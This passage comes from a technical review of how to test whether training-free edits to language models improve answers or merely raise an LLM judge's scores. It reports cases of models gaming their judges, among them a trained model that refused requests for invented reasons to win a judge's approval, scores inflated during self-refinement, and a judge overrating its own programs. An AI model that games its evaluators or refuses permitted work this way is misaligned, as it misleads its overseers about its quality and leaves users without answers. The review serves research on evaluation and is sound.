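| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | – |
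| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | – |

The judges' disagreements ranged from about one of the 45 model pairs, between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, to about 13, between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6. The cut-off answers may have lowered the Arena-Hard figures.

Model family did not reliably predict which judges would agree. On Arena-Hard, Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's than to that of Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model. A judge from another family is still the sensible default, but its preferences won't necessarily be different.

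Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, mostly a newer or larger model beating an older or smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

The drop from 12 to 8 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because each extra judge adds ten runs and a single contrary run is enough for an ordering to fail. If each judge's verdict is instead the majority of its runs, 13 orderings hold under Gemini and 10 under all the judges, so at least one other judge still contradicts Gemini on three.

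One of the three compares two releases of one model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, so it resembles a test of an edit. Gemini ranked the newer release higher, both Sonnet judges ranked the older one higher, and Haiku's runs split five to five. In another, Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B. Gemini may have favoured a model from its own family, or the judges may have treated the cut-off answers differently.

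No human raters checked the 15 orderings Ayyagari chose, so when one fails, we can't tell which judge was right. The sample is also too small to show how often published gains would fail. It does show that changing the judge is most likely to change the result for closely matched models, such as a model and its edited copy.

### Preference for a judge's own family

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family or whether that family simply writes better answers. They had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models answer 194 prompts. Judges from all four families then compared each of the six pairs of answers per prompt in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers.

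The obvious measure of a judge's bias toward its own model family is how much more often it picks that family's answers than those of the other three. With the Qwen judge, Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons, counting contradictory verdicts as half a win. The four families' win rates under any judge add up to 200%, so the other three averaged 46.0%, and the Qwen judge looks biased by 16 points. By the same measure, the Yi judge has no bias.

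But every judge tended to prefer Qwen's answers, and Yi's were generally the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore write judge $j$'s support for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how strong the family's answers are on average across the judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Both average to zero across the families, and $\gamma_{jc}$ also averages to zero across the judges. Comparing families within one judge gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing judges on one family's answers gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, because $b_f$ is the same for all of them and cancels.

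| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

All four judges favoured their own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The Yi judge, which had looked unbiased, favoured Yi as much as the Qwen judge favoured Qwen.

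This comparison would still be misleading if, for example, the Qwen judge were unusually good at recognizing real strengths in Qwen's answers. To test this, two people labeled a sample of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. On 248 pairs where they agreed, adding the human verdict to a regression hardly changed the same-family effect (0.370 in log-odds without it and 0.382 with it). This provides no evidence that better answers explain the preference, though the labels are a noisy measure of quality because the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

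Familiarity may explain more of the same-family effect. On average, judges assigned each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' text. Adding this predictability to a regression that also controlled for quality, style and length cut the effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and something else could make a family's text both more predictable to its own judge and preferred by it.

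Most of this preference should cancel out when we compute an edit's gain. The original and edited models belong to the same family, so a judge from that family raises both scores, and the gain is affected only if it raises one more than the other. The risk is greater when the edit moves the model's style toward the judge's family, as a steering vector built from answers that family's judges score highly might. The whole difference between families was at most 8.4 points in this study, so a partial move would probably have a smaller effect.

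### An optimized instruction for a research agent

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) re-judged an edit to a model's instructions. Their agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They made the edit with GEPA, a search method in which a second model read records of the agent's work and comments on its weakest citations, then rewrote the instructions.

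The score runs from 0 to 1. A report that gives the wrong answer scores 0. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant, support the claims and are properly numbered. Smaller OpenAI models judged relevance and support.

The best instructions raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for selection, and by 0.079 (from 0.702 to 0.781) on 500 held-out tasks that shared no topics with those 24. Two more searches with different random seeds produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same held-out tasks.

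Lumer and colleagues then re-scored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original OpenAI judges. Both gains are positive, but 12 tasks are far too few to settle much. In the main test, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.09 for an average over 12. Neither gain is clearly different from zero by itself, and the difference between them is weak evidence that the edit raises Claude's scores more than the OpenAI judges' scores.

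Two other results are more convincing. First, an author labeled a small set of citations without seeing the judges' decisions. On relevance, the OpenAI judge agreed with these labels 77.8% of the time and Claude 91.1%. On whether the source supported the claim, each agreed with them 80.0% of the time. Second, the share of cited pages that exist in the collection rose from 82.7% to 91.3% on 200 held-out tasks. A simple lookup checks this, so the judges' preferences can't explain the increase.

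The winning instructions also had a flaw that no second judge could detect. Almost half of their text consisted of training questions paired with answers. Every judge should accept a correct memorized answer, so only testing on new topics can show whether the edit does anything else. The memorized text seems to have been useless here, because the gain on the 24 training questions was just 0.090, close to the held-out gain.

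The gain did reverse in one variant of the search, in which GEPA received a single number instead of comments on each kind of fault. Its instructions gained 0.040 on the selection tasks but lost 0.021 on 120 new ones, averaged over two runs. Because the tasks changed between those two scores, the reversal is probably a failure to generalize to new tasks and is weak evidence about the effect of changing judges.

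### When ties count as successes

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether reward-guided decoding had only raised the scores given by its own reward model. Their method reshapes the reward before it influences the next word, so that clearly preferred continuations get a large but limited bonus. They compared it with ordinary reward-guided decoding and two simpler ways of rescaling the reward.

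GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to 300 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The reshaped method's win–tie rate is the share of pairs in which its answer scored at least as high as the other. This rate averaged 66.8% against ordinary reward guidance and ranged from 59.3% to 76.0% across all the comparisons. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gains in reward were "not driven by reward hacking".

That conclusion needs the share of ties. Two identical models would tie every time and give a win–tie rate of 100%. Call the rate $r$ and the share of ties $t$. The method wins $r - t$ of the comparisons and loses $1 - r$, so it is ahead only if

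$$t < 2r - 1$$

| Win–tie rate | Losses | Ties that would make the two methods level |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3% | 40.7% | 18.6% |
| 66.8% | 33.2% | 33.7% |
| 76.0% | 24.0% | 52.0% |

At the average rate of 66.8%, the reshaped method is ahead only if fewer than about a third of the comparisons are ties. At 59.3%, that threshold falls to just under a fifth. Ties could well be common, because both methods start from the same model, use the same reward model and differ mostly in how strongly they apply it. The usual win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, would show which method is ahead. It equals $r - t/2$, where $r$ is the reported rate and $t$ is the share of ties.

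The choice of opponent is a second problem. A win over ordinary reward guidance shows that reshaping helps, but both methods could be worse than the unedited model. GPT-4 also may not have been fully held out, because Wang and colleagues set the reward strength just below the level where reward hacking began, and they define reward hacking as a fall in GPT-4's win–tie rate.

A low win–tie rate is much easier to interpret than a high one, which may consist mostly of ties. In the earlier test at higher reward strengths, ordinary reward guidance had a win–tie rate below 40% against the unedited model, so it lost more than 60% of the comparisons. This is one of the clearest cases of an edit that improved results under its own scorer but made them worse under another.

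Tests with other reward models give the reshaped method some better support. In three setups, one reward model guided the decoding and a different one scored the results, and the reshaped method beat all three alternatives each time. In one setup, the two reward models disagreed on 40.3% of answer pairs, so the scorer differed meaningfully from the guide, but the lead was small (−4.52 against −4.58 for ordinary guidance). These results make it less likely that reshaping suits only one reward model, but they don't include the unedited model.

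### A steering gain that disappeared

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, re-judged a related method without the problem of ties. The method changes decoding, although they call it steering. A separately trained model scores the ten most likely next tokens, and the system makes the high-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The dense version does this at every token, while the sparse version does it only where the language model is unsure what to write next.

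Hu, Zhang and colleagues used two reward models from the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2, one to provide the training signal for the token scorer and the other to grade the results. They describe the grader as independent, but models from one series may well share preferences, so they also had GPT-4o grade 100 answers per benchmark on a scale of 1 to 10.

The two scales are hard to compare directly, so the table shows each AlpacaEval gain and, in brackets, its size relative to the gap in score between the raw model and its official instruct version. The study also graded these instruct versions, which the models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

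| Model and method | Gain, reward model | Gain, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, dense | 1.61 (98%) | 0.23 (79%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, sparse | 3.65 (221%) | 0.31 (107%) |
| Qwen3-4B, dense | 7.31 (95%) | 0.01 (2%) |
| Qwen3-4B, sparse | 8.68 (113%) | 0.52 (116%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, dense | 14.04 (60%) | 2.10 (62%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sparse | 13.87 (59%) | 2.26 (67%) |

For Qwen3-4B, the reward model rated dense steering almost as highly as the developer's own training. GPT-4o's average grade was essentially unchanged, at 7.17 before dense steering and 7.18 after. GPT-4o did give higher grades to the instruct version (7.62) and to sparse steering (7.69), so an insensitive judge is not the obvious explanation. The most likely explanation is that dense steering produced text that the reward models scored higher but GPT-4o did not rate as better.

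With only 100 answers, differences of a few tenths could be chance, and the percentages for the two Qwen models are calculated from small gaps in GPT-4o's grades. The Llama result is more reliable because its gain is large on both the reward model's scale and GPT-4o's, and covers nearly the same share of the gap on each.

The gains also held up on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Dense steering raised GPT-4o's grades from 3.27 to 8.11 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 6.63 to 9.56 for Qwen3-4B and from 1.53 to 5.49 for Llama 3.2 3B. The judges diverged less here, perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether a model has refused than on whether an ordinary answer is good.

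Hu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's grades "help rule out reward hacking". That seems fair for most of their results. The dense Qwen3-4B result is an exception, which an average over all the models and benchmarks would have hidden.

### Judges that are wrong together

Judges from different families can share the same mistake. In Ayyagari's study, all three judges with complete AlpacaEval results, which came from two families, ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. Length may have been a large part of the reason, because Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus when Ayyagari kept only prompts where a model's answer was close to the baseline's length.

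Adding more judges helps only up to a point. If each of $n$ judges has a bias with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two biases have correlation $\rho$, the bias of their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$ points and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 1.5 for one judge, 1.22 for three and 1.11 for ten, and no number of judges brings it below 1.06. In the worked example with the six-point gain, the average gain across a hundred new judges would still be about 2.0 points, of which only 0.9 would come from better quality.

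In a reinforcement-learning study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, one small model trained to satisfy one judge scored about 90% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing set under a different judge. The model had learned to refuse requests for made-up reasons and to present the refusals in a way that the judge rated above real answers. Checking the gain with the second judge would therefore have wrongly suggested that the training had worked very well.

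The study does not show that such a failure is likely after a small search, such as trying five values of an edit strength. Reinforcement learning has the judge score a great many answers and changes the model after each batch, so the model can build up an elaborate strategy that it would almost never have produced by chance. In a sweep over five strengths, the judge influences only a single choice among five versions, all along a direction fixed beforehand.

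However, the direction of an edit can itself be a problem. Weight extrapolation strengthens whatever the model learned in preference training, so if the model had started to exploit a judge during that training, a larger step could make the exploit more frequent, even without any search. Methods that build each new steering vector from the answers a scorer rates highest, or that compare a thousand merged models, also give the scorer much more influence than a short sweep does. The trained model is a more relevant warning for these methods.

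Reading a few dozen answers would expose invented refusals. A small preference among judges for longer or more confident answers is much harder to notice, and it is also the more likely reason a modest edit would score well with several judges at once.

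## Testing the gain with human raters and checkable tasks

If all LLM judges share a preference, switching judges will not reveal it. Human raters and tasks with answer keys can reveal it, because neither relies on a language model's judgment. But human raters have their own biases, and only some kinds of questions have answer keys.

### Setting up the comparison

Each rater sees a prompt with two answers, one from the original model and one from the edited model, and picks the better one. As in a test with an LLM judge, the prompts should be held out, and only the edited version that won the sweep should be compared with the original. The order of the answers should be random for every pair, and nothing on the screen should reveal which model wrote which answer or what the edit was meant to do.

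*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) follows most of these rules. Three people reviewed each of 320 held-out pairs and could answer A, B or tie. Each pair had a steered and an unsteered output, labeled A and B in random order. The question was also randomized. About half the time it was which output showed more of the quality the steering was meant to add, and otherwise it was which showed more of the opposite. The picks of a reviewer who always chose the more vivid output would therefore count for the steered output on some pairs and against it on others.

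Raters need enough knowledge to notice a mistake. Someone who can't check a piece of code or a medical answer will probably judge it by its confident tone and layout, which also sway LLM judges. A short trial on answers of known quality helps find raters who can tell good answers from bad ones.

Raters should be allowed to call a tie, since forcing a choice between two equally good answers only adds noise. The report should give wins, ties and losses separately, as it should for an LLM judge.

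### How many comparisons it takes

As with a judge's verdicts, the average of $n$ human verdicts has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To detect a true preference that lies $\delta$ away from 50%, the study needs $\delta$ to be several standard errors wide:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\,\delta^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, $z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning the study detects a real difference four times in five, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. If people prefer the edited model 54% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.04 and $n$ is about 1,230.

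| True preference for the edited model | Comparisons, 80% power | Comparisons, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 54% | 1,230 | 1,640 |
| 56% | 550 | 730 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 65% | 90 | 120 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 |

These counts exclude ties. If raters call a tie 30% of the time, getting 1,230 decisive verdicts takes about 1,760 comparisons.

A study with 50 comparisons can reliably detect only a preference of around 70% or more. If the true figure is 54%, the chance of a significant result is less than one in ten. A significant result in the edited model's favour requires at least 33 of the 50 verdicts, or 66%, so the measured lead over 50% would be at least four times the true one. A few dozen ratings can therefore show that an edit ruined the answers or improved them enormously, but they can't confirm or rule out a gain of a few points.

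Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the 90% version of this formula to human votes from Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% were within ten points of an even split. Votes between an edited model and its original will often be split more evenly than votes between two different models. Lee also proved that when a preference is slight across all kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments makes up for having too few.

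Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate $\delta$ before the main study. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives 56%, which implies a main study of about 730 judgments. The advice is sensible, but the pilot's 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the main study could need far more or far fewer judgments.

Several ratings of the same pair give less information about the average gain than the same number of ratings of different pairs. If $m$ people rate each pair and their verdicts correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of ratings is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With three raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3, 1,230 ratings count as about 770 independent ones. More raters make the verdict on each pair more reliable, but a developer who wants to measure an average gain should usually spend the money on more prompts.

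At the crowdworker price quoted for AlpacaEval, 1,230 judgments would cost about $370. Experts paid $25 an hour and taking five minutes per comparison would cost about $2,600. Expert judgments are too expensive for every setting in a sweep but affordable for one test of the winning setting.

### Essays revised for a model's score

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest direct evidence that a model judge's scores can rise when human approval does not, even without any training. In the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model acted as judge, grading the essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggesting improvements. A second copy rewrote the essay in response, and the two repeated this for five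 rounds.

The researchers also varied whether each copy could see one or three previous rounds of the dialogue. The four combinations gave 92 sequences of revisions for each model.

Twenty-three native English speakers with a humanities background were hired as raters and first tested on essays of known quality. Three raters graded each essay, using the same rubric as the LLM judge. They received the essays in shuffled order, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

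GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 scored the revised ones much higher than people did. In the last round, the human ratings fell while GPT-3.5's scores stayed high. Grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both sets of scores. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after the first revision or declined in the last few rounds.

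In one published example, the judge raised an essay's score for depth from 7 to 9 after small changes. The essay is about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team, and it ended with a joke about reaching the top three. In the second revision, the author copy reworded the opening paragraph and added two sentences after the joke. They were about "the importance of building trust" and the student's leadership style.

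The effect appeared when the judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was worse with three rounds than with one. When they could see different numbers of rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the human ratings of those revisions rose towards the end.

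Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the dialogue, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the judge's part in the revision, not from an inability to grade essays. An ordinary sweep starts a new conversation for every verdict, so it should mostly avoid this failure. A system that lets a model critique and rewrite its own answers is more exposed, so a developer should score its final output with a judge that has not seen the earlier drafts.

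Both models are long out of date, and a published replication with newer models and human raters is hard to find. The experiment shows that scores and human ratings can diverge without training, but it gives little idea of how often they do today.

### Human checks on steered models

Activation steering has had more human testing. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a judge-chosen edit with human raters. Their method, CCS, tries to remove incidental differences in topic and style from a steering vector before using it. They tested it on AxBench, a benchmark in which the steered model has to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An LLM judge graded each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the grades were combined so that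 a low grade on any of them lowered the total. The researchers used these scores to choose the steering strength.

Twenty-three people then rated 296 answers from CCS, three other steering methods and the unsteered model, without knowing which had produced each answer. They ranked the five in the same order as the judge did. CCS averaged 1.01 with both the people and the judge, while the runner-up scored 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. CCS won 58% to 67% of its direct comparisons with each alternative.

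This is good evidence that the settings the judge chose don't just suit its own preferences. But the human study left out the simplest alternative, instructing the unsteered model to focus on the concept, which the judge had scored above CCS on this benchmark. The ratings also measure whether the steering worked as intended, and a reader who just wants a good answer might prefer one without the extra concept.

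The Model Swarms study included a similar human test of merged models. The gains reported for ExPO were measured only by reward models and LLM judges, so a blind human comparison would add a good deal of evidence.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, checked individual verdicts on a larger scale. They sampled 1,200 texts from models steered, fine-tuned or prompted towards a concept, and rated each from 0 to 2 without knowing which method had produced it. They rated another 200 texts for whether an edit had removed toxic language. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

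| What the raters scored | Weighted kappa with the LLM judge | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 0.78 | 84% |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 85% |
| Following the instruction | 0.46 | 69% |
| Absence of toxic language | 0.86 | 86% |

The judge and the human raters disagreed most about how well answers followed instructions. In 176 cases the judge gave full marks and the raters gave 1. For example, when asked to "explain a belief", a model would define the word "belief" instead of explaining one, which the judge accepted and the raters did not. Macocco and colleagues correctly note that, after allowing for this mismatch, agreement is similar to that on the other measures. But these cases make up nearly half of all the disagreements on instructions, and the judge was usually more lenient than the raters. A developer who relied on the judge could miss an edit that makes answers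 drift slightly off the task.

The raters were the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about but not where each text came from. Their average agreement with one another was 0.82 on 30 texts that they all rated.

Their study also found no correlation between the judge's fluency scores and perplexity, a common shortcut for checking whether an edit has done damage. Some of the edits described earlier were checked this way. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity and still be unreadable. The share of distinct words in the text matched the fluency scores much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

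Human raters often confirm the direction of a steering effect but see a smaller effect than the automated score suggests. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of its authors each compared 200 pairs of emotional texts. They broadly agreed with GPT-4o about which steering methods worked better, but saw smaller differences between them. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers steered a model to write requests the way a real user would, and 30 people gave 1,200 ratings. From no steering to the highest strength, the human score rose by 1.54 points on a five-point scale and the judge's by 1.76. Human and judge scores correlated well on brevity (0.80) but much less on informality (0.44), where the people also agreed less with one another.

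In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama 3 model towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35, and 190 people rated the emotion and comprehensibility of the texts from 0 to 7. Ratings of fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80 and of disgust from 0.75 to 4.86, while surprise hardly changed. Comprehensibility fell as the strength increased. Ratings of joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and dropped to 3.83 at 0.35, but an automatic emotion classifier scored joy close to its maximum at 0.35. The classifier also largely missed the increase in anger, which people rated at 0.91 without steering and 3.10 at full strength. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15.

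Many other papers check the judge on a very small sample and then rely on it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses the AxBench judge and cites its original validation, in which five people scored 30 texts each. The judge's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.58, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other (0.57). *MetaSteer* (2026) compared its judge with one annotator on 50 outputs, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also used a single annotator. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten trained annotators compared three versions of the answers to 50 prompts, blind and in shuffled order, and rated the new method's answers highest.

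These checks can catch a judge that is badly wrong. They are less informative about small gains, because a judge can easily agree with human raters on a sample that mixes fluent text with broken text. A developer choosing between two nearly equal settings needs to know how often the judge is right about comparisons that close.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local judges grade 300 answers from a very weak model three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Qwen 2.5 7B's correlation with the human average was slightly better, at 0.34. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.97, which is extremely high for independent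 ratings on such a scale, so the result is worth repeating with other raters.

### Biases of human raters

Human raters can also favor an edit for the wrong reasons. In August 2024, LMSYS applied style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting, to Chatbot Arena's human votes. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. As with LLM judges, some of the raters' preference for longer or more formatted answers may have been deserved.

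Developers can tune a model to human voters just as they can to an LLM judge. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place result on Chatbot Arena, but the ranked model was an experimental version optimized for conversation, not the one Meta had released. LMArena, which runs the site, updated its policies and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version entered the ranking at around thirtieth place. Both versions were trained, so the case is not evidence about training-free edits, but it shows that a model ranked highly by human voters may not be available to download.

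Raters' expectations also matter. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page named either the real model, a stronger one or a weaker one. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

Before starting, people promised a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those promised a weaker one. Using the model narrowed that gap but did not close it. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it.

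People's performance with a model barely predicted how much their opinion of it changed. On two rating scales, a one-standard-deviation increase in performance was associated with changes in opinion of −0.01 and 0.11 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. The same increase in how well the model met their expectations was associated with changes of 0.47 and 0.50.

Morabito and colleagues may have missed a link with performance. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Noise that large would hide a moderate relationship. They also apply their conclusion to public leaderboards, but their participants each used a single named model, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters compare two anonymous ones. Their result is most worrying for unblinded trials, such as when a company tells its staff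 that they are trying an improved version and then asks whether they like it.

Raters who aren't told which model wrote a response can still recognize the model by its style. If the edited model always uses headings, they will soon notice, and those who like headings will keep voting for it. The length-matched comparisons described earlier can help show how much of a human preference depends on length, and a developer can also compare responses with matched formatting.

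### Judge scores and answer keys

Tests with answer keys don't depend on raters' tastes. Feuer and colleagues asked whether models that LLM judges prefer also do better on such tests. They first compared how several benchmarks scored eight leading models. Scores on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Scores from Arena-Hard's LLM judge correlated at 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM.

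With only eight models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these figures suggest a weak relationship but don't establish one. The human votes did only slightly better than the judge, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Preference and correctness seem to be partly separate, whether the preference comes from humans or an LLM judge.

The researchers also had the judge rate each answer on five criteria in addition to giving an overall score. Across models, the style rating correlated almost perfectly with the overall score (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determines the overall score, because the judge may rate an answer's style highly when it already favors the answer. The earlier tests, which changed the tone or a fact and measured the effect on the score, are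 better evidence about causes.

Their most useful result for someone editing a model comes from scoring three models on SOS-Bench before and after preference training. SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| Starting model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
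| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

All three improved greatly according to the judge, but world knowledge fell each time. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Magpie's safety gain is real, and Magpie also had the largest gain under the judge, so the judge's preference matched a real improvement in at least one case.

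These models went through ordinary training on UltraFeedback, which was also used to train several of the models ExPO was tested on. Weight extrapolation extends such training, so applying it to one of these models is likely to change the judge's score more than factual accuracy. A developer who does this should check whether accuracy falls.

In a newer experiment without any training, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, judge them itself and pick one to submit. Unit tests that the judge never saw showed whether the program worked. The judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true one with one program per problem, and 59 points higher with the judge's pick from 16. The share of submitted programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. This resembles the essay study,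 with unit tests in place of human raters.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, also overrated the programs it picked from the same pool, by 38 points. Combining judges did not solve the problem either. In a related test, three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

Zhou gives a simple account of when this can happen. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $a(1-r) + (1-a)f$, so it exceeds the truth by

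$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a\,r \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap can be as large as 71 points for a model that is right 29% of the time, but only 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model usually fails, which are often the ones a developer hopes to improve.

Making the judge write its own solution before assessing the program cut the larger judge's gap from 38 points to 23. It made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The step doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since the failing program still won in Yorke's test. For code and mathematics, running the tests or checking the answer is better than improving the judge.

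### Better writing with unchanged test scores

An edit can improve a model's writing without changing any of these scores. A multiple-choice exam like MMLU records only which option the model picks, so it can't show whether an explanation is clear, a letter strikes the right tone or a summary puts the main point first. Macocco and colleagues similarly object to using MMLU to check steering, because the format can't reveal changes in how a model writes.

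Feuer and colleagues propose to call one model better aligned than another if it scores higher on knowledge, instruction following and safety. By that standard, an edit that only made every answer easier to read would not count as an improvement. The tests are still the right evidence for disputing a claim that an edit improves accuracy, and they can reveal losses like those on MMLU and instruction following described earlier.

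A score may also stay the same even though the edit has a small effect. Suppose that, on a test of 500 questions, an edit corrects 25 wrong answers and makes 25 right answers wrong. The measured change is zero, but its standard error is 1.4 points, so the true effect could be a loss or a gain of almost three points.

Suppose blind raters prefer the edited model's emails 58% of the time over a thousand comparisons, and its accuracy on those 500 questions is the same as before. The developer has good evidence that the emails are better, but none that the model's answers are more accurate. Emails often include details that anyone can check, such as dates, names and prices, and whether they keep to a word limit. Checking these in the rated emails would show whether the version people preferred also contained more errors.
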